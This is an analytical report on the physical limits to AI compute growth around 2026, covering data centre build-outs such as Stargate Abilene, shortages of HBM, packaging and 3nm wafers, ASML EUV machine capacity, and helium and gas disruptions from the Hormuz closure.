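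Abilene is the best test of both sides, because Epoch AI and Zitron each made predictions about it. The campus is the first site of Stargate, a $500 billion programme led by OpenAI, Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. It has eight buildings, each designed for 50,000 Blackwells and about 103 MW of IT power. In March 2026 Zitron wrote that only two were finished. On 17 April Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) estimated that four were running and put capacity at 0.6 GW. Five days later Oracle posted a figure that implied about 200 MW of IT power, which confirmed Zitron's count, and Epoch AI halved its estimate to 0.3 GW.

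Zitron wrongly predicted that Abilene, at its pace at the time, would be complete in late 2027, and he dismissed the builder's target of October 2026. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, updated on 1 November 2026, estimates 824 MW of IT power and 1.02 million H100-equivalents, which matches all eight buildings at full size. If that is right, Oracle brought about 300,000 Blackwells into service there in little more than six months. Epoch might be counting buildings slightly before their chips are working, as it did in April, but its estimate would have to be badly wrong for the 2027 forecast to be right.

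Abilene was still behind its developers' own schedule. In a mid-2025 presentation, Lancium, which developed the land, had promised 1.2 GW by the end of that year. News reports called the campus open when one of its eight buildings was running. Amazon similarly described New Carlisle as "fully operational" in October 2025, with seven of 30 planned buildings in use. Zitron is right that companies present the first phase of a project as the whole, which is another reason to distrust totals compiled from announcements. CoreWeave, for example, advertised 3.1 GW of contracted power when its active power was 0.85 GW.

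Stargate's seven sites have more than 9 GW planned by 2029, but in April Epoch AI found no operating capacity at the six outside Abilene. In July its *OpenAI Stargate Milam* still reported none at the site in Milam County, Texas, where it projects 857 MW. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays* (2026) describes a study by the satellite analysis firm SynMax, which saw signs of possible delay at 40% of AI data centre sites. At Stargate's Shackelford County campus, due to deliver in the second half of 2026, images from early April showed six cleared plots, with signs of building on only one. The companies deny being behind schedule.

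Zitron's remark in May that nobody had yet built a one-gigawatt data centre was also fair at the time, at least for IT power. New Carlisle passed that mark in the autumn.

### What rental prices can tell

GPU rental prices rose 30% in early 2026, even for the H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022. According to *Silicon ceiling*, customers who couldn't get newer GPUs were turning to older ones, and Amazon had nearly sold out of access to its own Trainium2 chips.

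This rules out the idea that GPUs were piling up because nobody wanted them. It does not by itself refute Zitron, who thinks computing power is scarce because data centres are not opening. Customers need GPUs that are installed and powered, so the rental price would rise whether chips or buildings were scarce. But if the shortage was of buildings and owners had two million Blackwells in storage, they could fill any data centre as soon as it had power. Ivan Chiam of SemiAnalysis reported in the same article that there were not enough chips to fill the data centres then under construction.

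## Shortages of chip packaging, memory and wafers since 2023

Chiam reported that data centres were waiting for chips in 2026. If so, the limit was in the factories that make the chips. An AI chip needs processor dies cut from leading-edge wafers, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the advanced packaging that joins them. Each of these has been scarce at times since 2023. Suppliers have repeatedly reported being sold out, yet AI chip sales kept growing quickly.

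### Three inputs and their makers

A chip factory prints circuits on a 12-inch silicon wafer and cuts it into dozens of dies. AI chips mostly use the 5-nanometre and 3-nanometre manufacturing generations, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes roughly 90% of the wafers for those generations. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips that feed the processor data much faster than ordinary memory can. TSMC then mounts the dies and memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a process it calls CoWoS. Epoch AI assumes that the wafer is ready about ten weeks before the finished chip is sold, and that packaging starts about eight weeks before the sale.

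Adding capacity takes years. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that developing a new generation of chip technology, building the factories and raising their output takes five to seven years. Adding a factory for an existing generation takes less time. In October 2026 TSMC announced an extra 3-nanometre plant in Tainan that should start production in the first half of 2028. New packaging plants take three years to reach full output, and their machines arrive six to eight months after an order, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Drágulhat a TSMC fejlett chipcsomagolása* (2026). Memory makers need finished cleanrooms, the dust-free halls where chips are made, before they can install more machines.

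### Packaging first, then memory

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates how much of each input went to four American designers of AI chips: Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. In late 2024 and early 2025 they used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity. TSMC then roughly doubled that capacity, from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a year later, and the four companies' share fell to 80–85%.

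By then HBM had become the scarcer input. China had been a major buyer in 2024, and Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks there in December alone, before new American export controls blocked most sales to China. Even without Chinese competition, the four designers took nearly all the HBM made in the second half of 2025, because they were making more chips and putting more memory on each one. Nvidia's B300, for example, carries 288 gigabytes, 50% more than the first Blackwell chips. Their spending on chip components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the $30 billion increase.

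Epoch predicted in 2024 that packaging and HBM would limit chip production, and for two years they did. Wafers were less of a constraint. The four designers used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge wafers in 2024 and 2025, while makers of phone, PC and networking chips used most of the rest. The factories were busy, but an AI company could get more wafers by outbidding those customers.

### What AI can take from other buyers

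The supply of an input made only for AI can grow only as fast as its makers expand production. If other industries use the input too, AI companies can also get more of it by taking a larger share, and they can usually pay more than a phone maker can.

By Epoch's estimates, the world produced about 3.8 million 3- and 5-nanometre wafers in 2025, so 11% is about 420,000 wafers. The table shows how far AI could have grown from there without any new factories. The last column assumes that the computing power of chips sold keeps growing 2.5-fold a year and that newer chips provide no more computing power per wafer.

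| Share of other buyers' wafers that AI takes | Wafers for AI | Multiple of 2025 | Growth this would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 1.3 million | 3 times | 1.2 years |
| Half | 2.1 million | 5 times | 1.8 years |
| All | 3.8 million | 9 times | 2.4 years |

Newer designs usually get more computing from each wafer, which would lengthen these times. But AI companies can take wafers from phones and PCs only once, and taking even half would halve the supply for those products.

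HBM is also partly a shared input, because the same factories make ordinary DRAM, the working memory in phones, PCs and servers. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) report in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* that a gigabit of HBM takes about three times as much wafer as a gigabit of ordinary DRAM, and nearly four times as much in the newest generation, HBM4. They calculate that a 25% fall in shipments of consumer devices would free ordinary DRAM equal in gigabits to nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand. But because of those ratios, the same wafers would yield only 20–27% more HBM. They expected a fall of 10–15%, which would allow 8–16% more.

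Memory makers also had less reason to switch production to HBM in 2026. Ordinary DRAM became so expensive that its profit margins approached or passed those on HBM, which they had already sold at contract prices. Chip designers who want more HBM will therefore have to pay more for it.

Data centre builders can afford to pay more for memory. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports a forecast by the Taiwanese research firm TrendForce that HBM4 will cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027. A Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes, so its memory would cost $6,900–12,700. Memory for the 256,000 GPUs in Liu's one-gigawatt data centre would cost $1.8–3.2 billion, or 4–7% of the $47 billion total. Doubling the price of HBM would therefore raise the cost of the site by no more than 7%.

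### The move to 3-nanometre wafers

In March 2026 Chiam and colleagues argued that TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers had become one of the biggest limits on AI, perhaps the biggest. Phones and PCs had used most of these wafers until then. In 2026 Nvidia's Rubin and Amazon's Trainium3 moved to them, while Google sharply increased production of its own 3-nanometre chips. TSMC was not ready because its yearly investment had only passed its previous peak in 2025. It could not add machines without more cleanrooms, and Chiam and colleagues expected it to fall short of demand for two years.

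They forecast that AI would take just under 60% of 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. These shares are far above Epoch's 11%, partly because they cover only the newest generation that AI chips use in volume and partly because they include the processors and network chips that work alongside AI chips. On this forecast, AI is quickly using up the wafers it can take from others. Going from just under 60% to 86% would give AI about 45% more wafers even if TSMC's output did not grow, but taking the last 14% would then add only 16%.

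Phones alone were due to use 437,000 of these wafers in 2026. Chiam and colleagues calculate that moving a quarter of them to AI would be enough for about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs, if memory and packaging were available. At about 5.6 kilowatts each, including cooling, those GPUs would need 4 GW, or 15% of the 27 GW estimated earlier for all AI chips sold that year.

TSMC usually stops adding capacity for a chip generation once it reaches its target, but demand for AI chips has led it to keep expanding 3-nanometre production. TrendForce lists new 3-nanometre factories due in Tainan in the first half of 2027, in Arizona in the second half, and in Japan in 2028. TSMC is also converting 5-nanometre machines to 3-nanometre work. Its investment rose from $29.8 billion in 2024 to $40.9 billion in 2025, and it plans to spend $60–64 billion in 2026.

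TSMC had nearly 20 factories under construction in October, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026). It also expected its output of 2-nanometre wafers, the next generation, to more than double in 2027. Before committing the money, TSMC sent its own staff to check construction and power supplies at American data centres. Wei said the findings were good, which is some evidence that chips are not piling up in warehouses.

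The packaging shortage has eased but not ended. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* cites a TrendForce estimate that the gap between CoWoS supply and demand would narrow from 20% to 10% during 2026. In September, however, Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that all three were still scarce, and by October TSMC was considering raising CoWoS prices by up to 20%. Larger packages with more memory stacks also slow the packaging machines down. TSMC is aiming for a CoWoS capacity of 200,000 wafers a month in 2027, nearly three times its capacity at the end of 2025. Chiam and colleagues point out that TSMC has no reason to build more packaging capacity than its wafers can fill, so packaging can be expected to stay somewhat tight.

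### Memory prices and sold-out factories

Contract prices for DRAM rose about 80% in the second quarter of 2026 and 40% in the third, according to 东方财富网's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026). If prices rose another 10% in the fourth quarter, the low end of TrendForce's forecast for ordinary DRAM, they would have nearly tripled in nine months. TrendForce expects the increases to shrink during 2027, to between zero and 5% a quarter in the second half.

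SK Hynix's revenue in the third quarter was 328% higher than a year earlier, and its operating profit was 80% of revenue, according to Nam (2026), in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*. The company expects the memory shortage to last through 2030. 董 (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*, reported that it told investors its DRAM and HBM were effectively sold out until 2029 and customers were asking for more than twice as much as it could supply.

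Calling SK Hynix's capacity for 2027 and 2028 "sold out" is generous, because signed agreements cover just over half of it and the claim also counts orders that customers are still negotiating. The agreements include deposits, so buyers would lose money by walking away. But SK Hynix benefits when customers fear a long shortage, and buyers who expect one may ask for more than they need.

Changes in customers' designs are better evidence of scarcity. Some customers are moving from 12-layer HBM stacks to eight-layer ones so that they can build more AI chips from the same amount of memory. They would have little reason to do this if wafers were much scarcer than memory, so HBM was probably at least as scarce as wafers in late 2026.

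SK Hynix plans to invest much more in 2027 and to raise output at its first factory in Yongin, south of Seoul. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines. New factories will add less memory than they once did, because HBM uses much more wafer area per gigabit than other memory and memory circuits have become harder to shrink. SK Hynix expects the quantity of DRAM sold worldwide to grow by about 25% in 2027. Manufacturers can increase HBM output faster than that, but only by leaving less wafer capacity for other memory.

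High prices also make AI spending a poor guide to AI computing. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecast in August that the big cloud companies' capital spending would rise 98% in 2026 and 50% in 2027, with memory and storage making up 47% of the total in 2026 and 68% in 2027. If so, their spending on everything else, including processors and buildings, would fall by about 9% in 2027. That does not fit well with TSMC's expansion, so the 68% is probably too high. HBM can explain only a small part of that share, since it makes up at most 7% of the cost of Liu's data centre. The rest would have to be ordinary server memory and storage.

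In November, TrendForce lowered its 2027 memory forecasts because some cloud companies had begun to cut their orders, according to 凤凰网's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026). It still expects DRAM to be scarce throughout 2027, because other cloud companies quickly took the supply those buyers gave up. It expects a surplus and falling prices for flash memory, which stores data on drives.

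### Phones and PCs

Phone makers began 2026 with orders that assumed a small rise in sales. By March, Chiam and colleagues saw signs that sales would instead fall by a little more than 10%, as more expensive memory raised phone prices. TrendForce reported in October that phone production was still shrinking (蘇, 2026, *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲*). Manufacturers had used up the memory they had bought at lower prices, and suppliers were moving production capacity to memory for servers.

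PC makers expected supply to tighten further, so they were buying as much as they could even though expensive components were hurting laptop sales. Some considered going back to an older type of graphics memory to save money. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, quotes industry sources who expect the leading makers' DRAM supply to shrink by 30–50% for two or three quarters. This can't be a forecast of total output if SK Hynix is right about growth in 2027. It more likely describes the supply left for buyers without long-term agreements.

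Judging by TSMC's accounts, phone companies had not given up many wafers by then. Phones' share of its revenue fell from 29% in 2025 to 21% in the third quarter of 2026, while the share from high-performance computing, which includes AI chips, rose from 58% to 68%. But total revenue grew so much that phones still brought in about $9.8 billion that quarter, up from a quarterly average of $8.9 billion in 2025. Higher wafer prices and the autumn launch season may explain the increase.

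The memory shortage harms people who buy phones and PCs, but it does not slow AI in the same way, because memory makers have more capacity to sell to data centres when fewer people can afford a new phone.

### Growth while suppliers were sold out

HBM was sold out for nearly all of the period since 2023, so that period is a good test of whether sold-out supply means growth is about to stall, as people often infer. In October 2025 the South Korean news outlet Asiae reported that SK Hynix's HBM had been sold out since 2023. The table uses Epoch's estimates of supply.

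| Quantity | Start | End of 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS capacity, wafers a month | 13,000–16,000 (end of 2023) | 65,000–75,000 | 4.8 times |
| World HBM sales in a quarter | $2.5 billion (early 2024) | $11.2 billion | 4.5 times |
| World output of 3-nanometre wafers in a quarter | 80,000 (early 2024) | 445,000 | 5.6 times |
| Computing power of AI chips sold in a quarter | Early 2024 | At 2.5-fold growth a year | 5 times |

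HBM sales fell only once in this period, by about 13% in early 2025, just after the export controls took effect. They passed their earlier peak the next quarter. Part of the growth in dollar sales came from more expensive generations of HBM, so the quantity of memory grew less than 4.5-fold.

A supplier is sold out when customers have booked all the capacity it expects to have, including capacity it has yet to add. In October 2025 SK Hynix had already settled its HBM supply for 2026, yet it expected its DRAM shipments to grow by more than 20% that year, according to The Star's *Nvidia supplier SK Hynix offers bullish outlook after record quarterly profit* (2025). A sold-out supplier can still grow, but no faster than it planned.

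Shortages probably help explain why chip sales have grown more slowly since 2023, although nobody can say how much of the slowdown they caused. TSMC's forecast suggests that growth will slow further. In the company's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei predicted that revenue from AI chips would grow by a mid-to-high-fifties percentage a year from 2024 to 2029, or nearly tenfold in total. If each dollar buys 35% more computing power every year, as Aschenbrenner assumed, total computing power would grow about 2.1-fold a year.

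Until about 2027, part of that growth can come from wafers that would otherwise go to other buyers. By then AI chips will already use most of the 3-nanometre wafers, so further growth will depend mainly on new factories and on how many lithography machines their owners can get.

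## How many AI chips the world's lithography machines can make

TSMC and the memory makers can make more AI chips only if they can equip the factories they are building. The hardest machines to get print the finest circuits with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all of them. In the March 2026 podcast interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted that these machines would become the main limit on AI computing by 2028 or 2029. He estimated that making the chips for one gigawatt of AI computing takes about 3.5 EUV machines. The world should have about 700 machines by the end of the decade, enough for 200 GW.

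### From wafers to 3.5 machines

A lithography machine shines light through a stencil, called a mask, onto a wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical. The factory then etches the pattern, adds material and repeats the process for the next layer. A 3-nanometre wafer needs about 70 layers, of which about 20 need EUV light. Each pass through the machine exposes the whole wafer once.

Patel was describing a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips and the chips that work alongside them. This probably means IT power, since Patel put the cost at about $50 billion, close to Liu's $47 billion for the same chips.

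| Wafers for one gigawatt | Number | EUV exposures per wafer | Exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-nanometre | 55,000 | 20 | 1.1 million |
| 5-nanometre | 6,000 | Not given | 0.9 million for these two rows together |
| Memory (DRAM) | 170,000 | Not given, but about 5 | |
| Total | 231,000 | | 2 million |

The figure of five exposures per memory wafer follows from the total. Even if every 5-nanometre wafer needed 20 exposures, those wafers would account for only 0.12 million exposures, leaving 4.6 for each memory wafer.

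Patel assumed that a machine exposes 75 wafers an hour and works 90% of the time:

75 × 0.9 × 8,760 hours = 591,000 exposures a year

2 million ÷ 591,000 = 3.4 machines

Patel rounded this up to 3.5. The number of 3-nanometre wafers may be too high. In another SemiAnalysis calculation, Chiam and colleagues estimated that 109,000 of these wafers would be enough for 700,000 Rubin GPUs, or 6.4 GPUs per wafer. At that rate, the 256,000 GPUs in Liu's data centre would need 40,000 wafers, which lowers the result to 2.9 machines. The two calculations may differ in which companion chips they include.

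### 200 gigawatts a year

Patel's 200 GW figure is a yearly limit, although he didn't say "a year" when he gave it. In the derivation, 3.5 machines make the chips for one gigawatt in a year, and they can do the same the next year. Patel also compared the figure with a plan by OpenAI's Sam Altman to add a gigawatt a week by 2030. That is 52 GW a year, which Patel described as a 25% share.

If 200 GW were the total, AI chips would reach it in 2029 at current growth rates. As a yearly rate, it would allow more than 600 GW of chips between 2026 and 2030 if every EUV machine were used only for AI chips.

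Even so, the industry's stated ambitions exceed it. Elon Musk wants to launch 100 GW a year into space by 2028 or 2029, and Patel thinks Anthropic and Google will each need about as much as OpenAI. Together these come to 256 GW a year.

### The inputs that matter most

The table changes one of Patel's assumptions at a time. It uses the unrounded figure of 3.4 machines per gigawatt, so 700 machines give 207 GW a year.

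| Assumption changed | Machines per gigawatt | Chips 700 machines could make in a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 | 207 GW |
| 150 wafers an hour | 1.7 | 414 GW |
| 100 wafers an hour | 2.5 | 276 GW |
| 40,000 wafers of 3-nanometre chips | 2.9 | 243 GW |
| Machines working 80% of the time | 3.8 | 184 GW |
| Seven EUV exposures per memory wafer | 4.0 | 177 GW |
| Half the machines making other chips | 3.4 | 103 GW |

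The machines' speed and AI's share of them matter most, and both are uncertain. On ASML's July 2026 earnings call, transcribed in Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), finance chief Roger Dassen mentioned "230 configurations" of the newest machines, apparently their rated speed in wafers per hour. That is about three times Patel's figure of 75. Chipmakers can't reach the rated speed, partly because they use more light per wafer than the rating assumes, and many installed machines are older and slower. But Patel said he was ignoring speed improvements for simplicity, so 75 is probably too low for 2030.

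### Why output responds slowly

ASML assembles each machine from four main parts. Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego, makes the light source, which hits each falling droplet of tin with a laser three times so that it gives off EUV light. Another site, in Connecticut, makes the stage that moves the mask. The wafer stage and the optics come from Europe. The German company Zeiss makes most of the optics. Each machine has about 18 mirrors, coated with many extremely thin layers, and a small flaw in a coating or curve ruins the mirror.

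The two stages accelerate in opposite directions at up to nine times the force of gravity, and each new layer must line up with the one below to within about three nanometres. Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss do this work, and newcomers can't learn it quickly. After testing a machine, ASML takes it apart, flies it to the customer in several planes, then rebuilds and retests it, which takes months.

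A wrong forecast can hold back shipments long afterwards. In 2025 ASML told Zeiss to prepare for far fewer immersion machines than customers turned out to want. As a result, shipments of these machines, an older type that uses deep-ultraviolet light, were low in the first half of 2026.

Buyers could pay double for the machines without much difficulty, so higher prices would do little to limit demand. The 3.5 machines cost about $1.2 billion, or 2.4% of the $50 billion cost of a gigawatt, and they can make chips for another gigawatt every year. But Patel says ASML has never raised prices faster than its machines improved, and that its suppliers expand cautiously because they remember earlier busts. Each company in the chain also tends to order a little less than its customer wants.

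A competitor is unlikely to add much to the supply of EUV machines before 2030. Patel expects China to have working machines by then but not to make many of them. ASML took five to seven years to get from its first working machines to mass production.

### ASML's plans

ASML may grow faster than Patel forecast. He expected about 70 machines in 2026, 80 in 2027 and a little over 100 a year by 2030. In July, ASML (2026) expected to ship about 65 in 2026, planned 30% more in 2027 and was studying a further 30% for 2028. That would mean about 85 in 2027 and 110 in 2028, two years ahead of Patel's schedule. These figures cover only the standard "low-NA" machines, not the few newer "high-NA" machines ASML sells, which print finer details.

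ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in July that the company could reach these numbers in its existing buildings and had enough capacity to meet demand. But by 14 October, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026), he was saying that planned supply for 2027 and 2028 would "not fully meet the demand of our customers", some of whom wanted to order for 2029 and even 2030. ASML is looking for ways to exceed the planned 30% increase in 2028, and in September it began building a second large campus in Eindhoven.

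ASML raised its 2026 sales forecast from €34–39 billion in January to €44–45 billion by October, partly because of customers' spending on upgrades to older machines. Factory construction was also a limit at the start of the year. Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿* (2026) summarises executives as saying that EUV shipments in 2026 depended mainly on when customers' new factories would be ready.

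Patel counted 250–300 machines in use before 2026. Adding ASML's planned output gives 510–560 at the end of 2028. If ASML then shipped 110 a year, the total at the end of 2030 would be 730–780, slightly above Patel's 700. It would be 840–890 if ASML kept raising output by 30% a year.

### Ways round the limit

More AI chips can be made on lithography machines that now make other chips. The AI chips added in 2026 need about 27 GW of power including cooling, of which 19 GW is IT power. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt of IT power, they used the output of about 67 machines, roughly a quarter of those in use at the start of the year. This is approximate because the 3.5 figure is based on Rubin, and many of the chips were Blackwells, which use different wafers.

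AI chip output could therefore nearly double if half the machines made AI chips, and quadruple if all of them did. But EUV machines also print 2-nanometre chips for phones, several kinds of processor and ordinary memory. Using every machine for AI would end production of new phones and PCs, and data centres need some of those other chips too, so half to three quarters is a more realistic upper limit. Patel doubts that much more capacity can shift to AI, because Nvidia is already the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix.

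Chipmakers could also use fewer EUV exposures. The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, suggested going back to 7-nanometre chips, which Chinese factories make by exposing the same layer several times with older machines. He noted that Nvidia's 7-nanometre A100 does about a third as much 16-bit arithmetic as the B100, a Blackwell chip. But he said part of the B100's advantage came from better design, which chipmakers could copy on the older process.

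Dylan Patel replied that this comparison makes the old process look better than it is. Large models run across many chips, and data moves much more slowly between chips than within one, so putting less computing into each chip hurts performance more than the comparison shows. He said that at 100 tokens a second, Blackwell runs some open models about 20 times faster than Hopper, the previous generation. But both use the same manufacturing generation, so that gain came from design and networking, and it supports the host's argument as much as Patel's. He accepted that companies might turn to older factories if they became desperate enough for computing power.

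Even if the processors used no EUV, memory would still need it. Memory wafers account for about 0.85 million of the 2 million EUV exposures each gigawatt requires, so a gigawatt would still take 1.4 EUV machines. The immersion machines for the older process are also in demand. ASML expects to ship about 130 of them in 2026, about the same as in 2025, and plans 30% more in 2027.

Fouquet said the two newest generations of DRAM memory use more EUV layers, because one EUV exposure is cheaper than several exposures on an immersion machine. High-NA machines could eventually reverse this increase in EUV exposures by doing in one exposure what takes a low-NA machine several. Intel already uses them for some of its processors. Ars Technica's *Top chipmakers embrace ASML’s $400M machines, agree to crucial chipmaking change* (2026) reports that TSMC and Samsung plan to adopt them in the next several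 years, and that the three companies agreed on a change that could raise the machines' output by 40%. The change will probably come too late to help much before 2029.

Faster machines should help sooner. Dassen said shipping 30% more machines in 2027 would add about 45% more wafer capacity, so the average machine would be about 12% more productive than those shipped in 2026. ASML also sells upgrades for machines that customers already have. Many are software, so they raise a factory's output almost at once.

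Better chips can also help, but only if they get more computing from each wafer. A chip that does the same work on the same area of silicon with less electricity eases the power shortage but needs just as many EUV exposures. If a new chip does more work by drawing more power, each gigawatt takes fewer wafers. Each Rubin GPU, for example, draws about twice as much power as a Blackwell and has the same number of processor dies. Moving to finer manufacturing generations has the opposite effect, because each wafer usually needs more EUV exposures.

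### When the limit would start to bind

At the growth rates given earlier, the power that each year's new chips need grows about 1.8-fold a year. It would rise from 19 GW of IT power in 2026 to 62 GW in 2028, 111 GW in 2029 and 199 GW in 2030.

The table compares this with ASML's planned output, assuming 110 machines a year from 2028. Machines count from the year after they ship, to allow for installation. The last row assumes slower growth of 1.5-fold a year, the rate implied by TSMC's forecast of its AI revenue.

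| Assumptions | First year short, with half the machines making AI chips | First year short, with all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 machines per gigawatt, demand growing 1.8-fold | 2028 | 2030 |
| 100 wafers an hour, demand growing 1.8-fold | 2029 | 2031 |
| 3.5 machines per gigawatt, demand growing 1.5-fold | 2030 | 2033 |

In the earliest case, demand in 2028 exceeds supply by only 1 GW, so a small change in any input would push the date into 2029. Extra output from ASML would have little effect on the early dates. If ASML raised production by 30% a year in 2029 and 2030, neither date in the first row would change.

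The most likely range is 2028 to 2031. The date would be later only if AI companies took nearly all the machines or demand grew much more slowly than it does now. Patel's estimate of 2028 or 2029 is at the early end, mainly because he left out faster machines.

AI computing would keep growing after that, but more slowly. Shipping 110 machines a year would increase the number in use by about 20% a year around 2030. If computing per watt still improved by 40% a year and each gigawatt of chips needed the same number of exposures, the combined computing power of new AI chips would grow about 1.7-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold. Faster machines would raise that rate.

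## Shipping: the Hormuz closure, helium and freight

The United States and Israel began a war against Iran on 28 February 2026, and within days Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. Nine months later most ships still avoided the strait, but TSMC was reporting record sales. Some people expect AI scaling to stop because its supply chain is fragile, and the closure tested this idea. According to the Financial Times' *How the Iran war could derail the AI boom*, making a chip can involve crossing more than 70 borders, so one blocked route might halt production.

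### What the closure cut off

The Hormuz closure blocked about 20% of the world's liquefied natural gas (LNG) and about a third of its helium. Most of the blocked gas and helium came from Qatar, whose plants extract helium from the waste gas of LNG production. With no ships leaving, full storage tanks would have forced the plants to shut, but attacks stopped them sooner. The Ras Laffan complex shut down on 2 March, and later strikes did damage that could take three to five years to repair, according to *Helium demand balloons as Mideast supplies deflate* (Krugel, 2026).

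Chip factories need helium mainly for etching, the step that removes material to form a circuit. A wafer may go through hundreds of etches, each at a tightly controlled temperature, and factories blow helium across its back to carry heat away. Scientific American's *The AI boom is dangerously dependent on helium* adds that the helium must be very pure, so a factory can need months of testing before changing suppliers.

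Taiwan and South Korea, which make most AI chips and their memory, were badly exposed to the closure. The Asia Group's *AI & Data Centers* (2026) estimates that Taiwan got 69% of its helium from the Gulf and South Korea 55%. *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) gives 88% for Taiwan, but that figure covers all rare gases and counts only supply from Qatar. Taiwan also got more than a third of its LNG from the Middle East. It generates 30–40% of its electricity from gas, so the closure threatened roughly a tenth to a seventh of its power. It keeps only about 11 days of LNG in reserve.

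Helium stocks were larger. Samsung and SK Hynix had enough to last until at least June, according to *The AI economy runs on helium* (Lichtenberg, 2026). But stockpiling has limits because helium leaks through seals, and liquid helium keeps for only about 45 days in its shipping containers.

### The predictions

Marko Papic, chief strategist at the investment research firm BCA Research, made the most pessimistic forecast. In late March he told the Financial Times that chip production would fall sharply unless the strait was working again within a month, and gave mid-April as the deadline. The newspaper expected stockpiles to soften the shock at first, followed by rationing and higher chip prices, and thought production might eventually stop.

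According to Transformer's *How the Iran war might affect the AI industry*, chipmakers would probably be fine until their helium stockpiles ran out around June, after which things could get worse. In April the credit-rating agency Moody's warned that helium was a critical input with no substitute at scale, though it acknowledged that buffers were adequate for the time being.

The Financial Times also expected American data centres to suffer, because exporters would send more gas abroad and push up prices at home. It noted that electricity makes up about half of a data centre's operating expenses. Electricity is about 7% of the total cost when chips and buildings are included, as in the one-gigawatt example.

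### Why chipmakers could outbid other buyers

In Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (10 April 2026), Josh You disagreed with most of these forecasts. TSMC used 25,000 GWh of electricity in 2024, about 8% of Taiwan's total. At the average industrial price of NT$3.81 per kilowatt-hour, that cost NT$95 billion, or about $3 billion. Epoch AI puts this at under 3% of TSMC's revenue for the year. Revenue was about $90 billion, so the share was slightly above 3%, but the difference does not affect the argument.

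TSMC keeps more than half of its revenue as operating profit. If its electricity price had doubled, that margin would have fallen by about three percentage points. Even a tenfold rise would have cut it by about 30 points and left the company profitable. TSMC's customers could also absorb higher prices. If Nvidia sells a GPU for $40,000 at a gross margin of 75%, it pays its suppliers $10,000 and makes $30,000 in gross profit. If electricity accounts for 3% of the $10,000, doubling its price would add about $300 to the cost of the GPU.

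When Epoch AI published this, gas prices in Europe and Asia had risen by about 70%. A government might still have cut off factories to keep homes supplied, but Taiwan and South Korea would probably have protected chip factories ahead of other businesses. Taiwan had also obtained a promise of LNG from a large producing country it did not name.

Helium is an even smaller expense, at under 1% of the cost of a processed wafer, so tripling its price adds less than 2% to that cost. Chipmakers therefore had little reason to use less of it. Suppliers usually give chipmakers and hospitals priority in a shortage.

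The world could supply about 184 million cubic metres of helium in 2025 and used about 170 million. Losing 30% of the supply would leave 129 million, 24% less than the world was using. Phil Kornbluth, a helium consultant, estimated a smaller gap of around 15% because he thought the surplus before the war was larger. Estimates of the chip industry's share of demand range from 10% to 24%. If chipmakers got all the helium they wanted during a 24% shortfall, everyone else would have to manage with 27–32% less. That would be a heavy cut for laboratories, balloon sellers and makers of optical fibre, but the remaining supply would still be at least three times what the chip industry needs.

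Transporting helium was harder than paying for it. The industry relies on about 2,000 specialised containers, and many were stuck in Qatar or at sea when the strait closed. Kornbluth expected the disruption to last at least two months after any reopening, while suppliers moved containers back into position.

Epoch AI also explained why American data centres would escape the gas shock. The United States produces more gas than it uses, and its export terminals were already running at full capacity before the war. This export bottleneck kept foreign buyers from bidding more gas away from American users, including data centres.

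Epoch AI was less confident in its forecast for data centres elsewhere. It thought an energy crisis might raise total costs by 10–20% in Europe and Asia, enough to stop some planned projects. That looks high for electricity alone. At Taiwan's industrial price of about 11 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity would be about 9% of the one-gigawatt site's yearly cost, so the electricity price would have to more than double to raise the total by 10%.

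### The strait, helium and chips by late 2026

Papic's condition for a crisis was met many times over. In early December, about eight ships a day crossed the strait with their transponders on, 6% of the pre-war 138, according to EconoTimes' *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline* (2026). Actual traffic was higher. *Vessels trickle through Strait of Hormuz as Middle East conflict persists* (Tan, 2026) reported in September that Gulf producers were still exporting oil on tankers with their transponders off.

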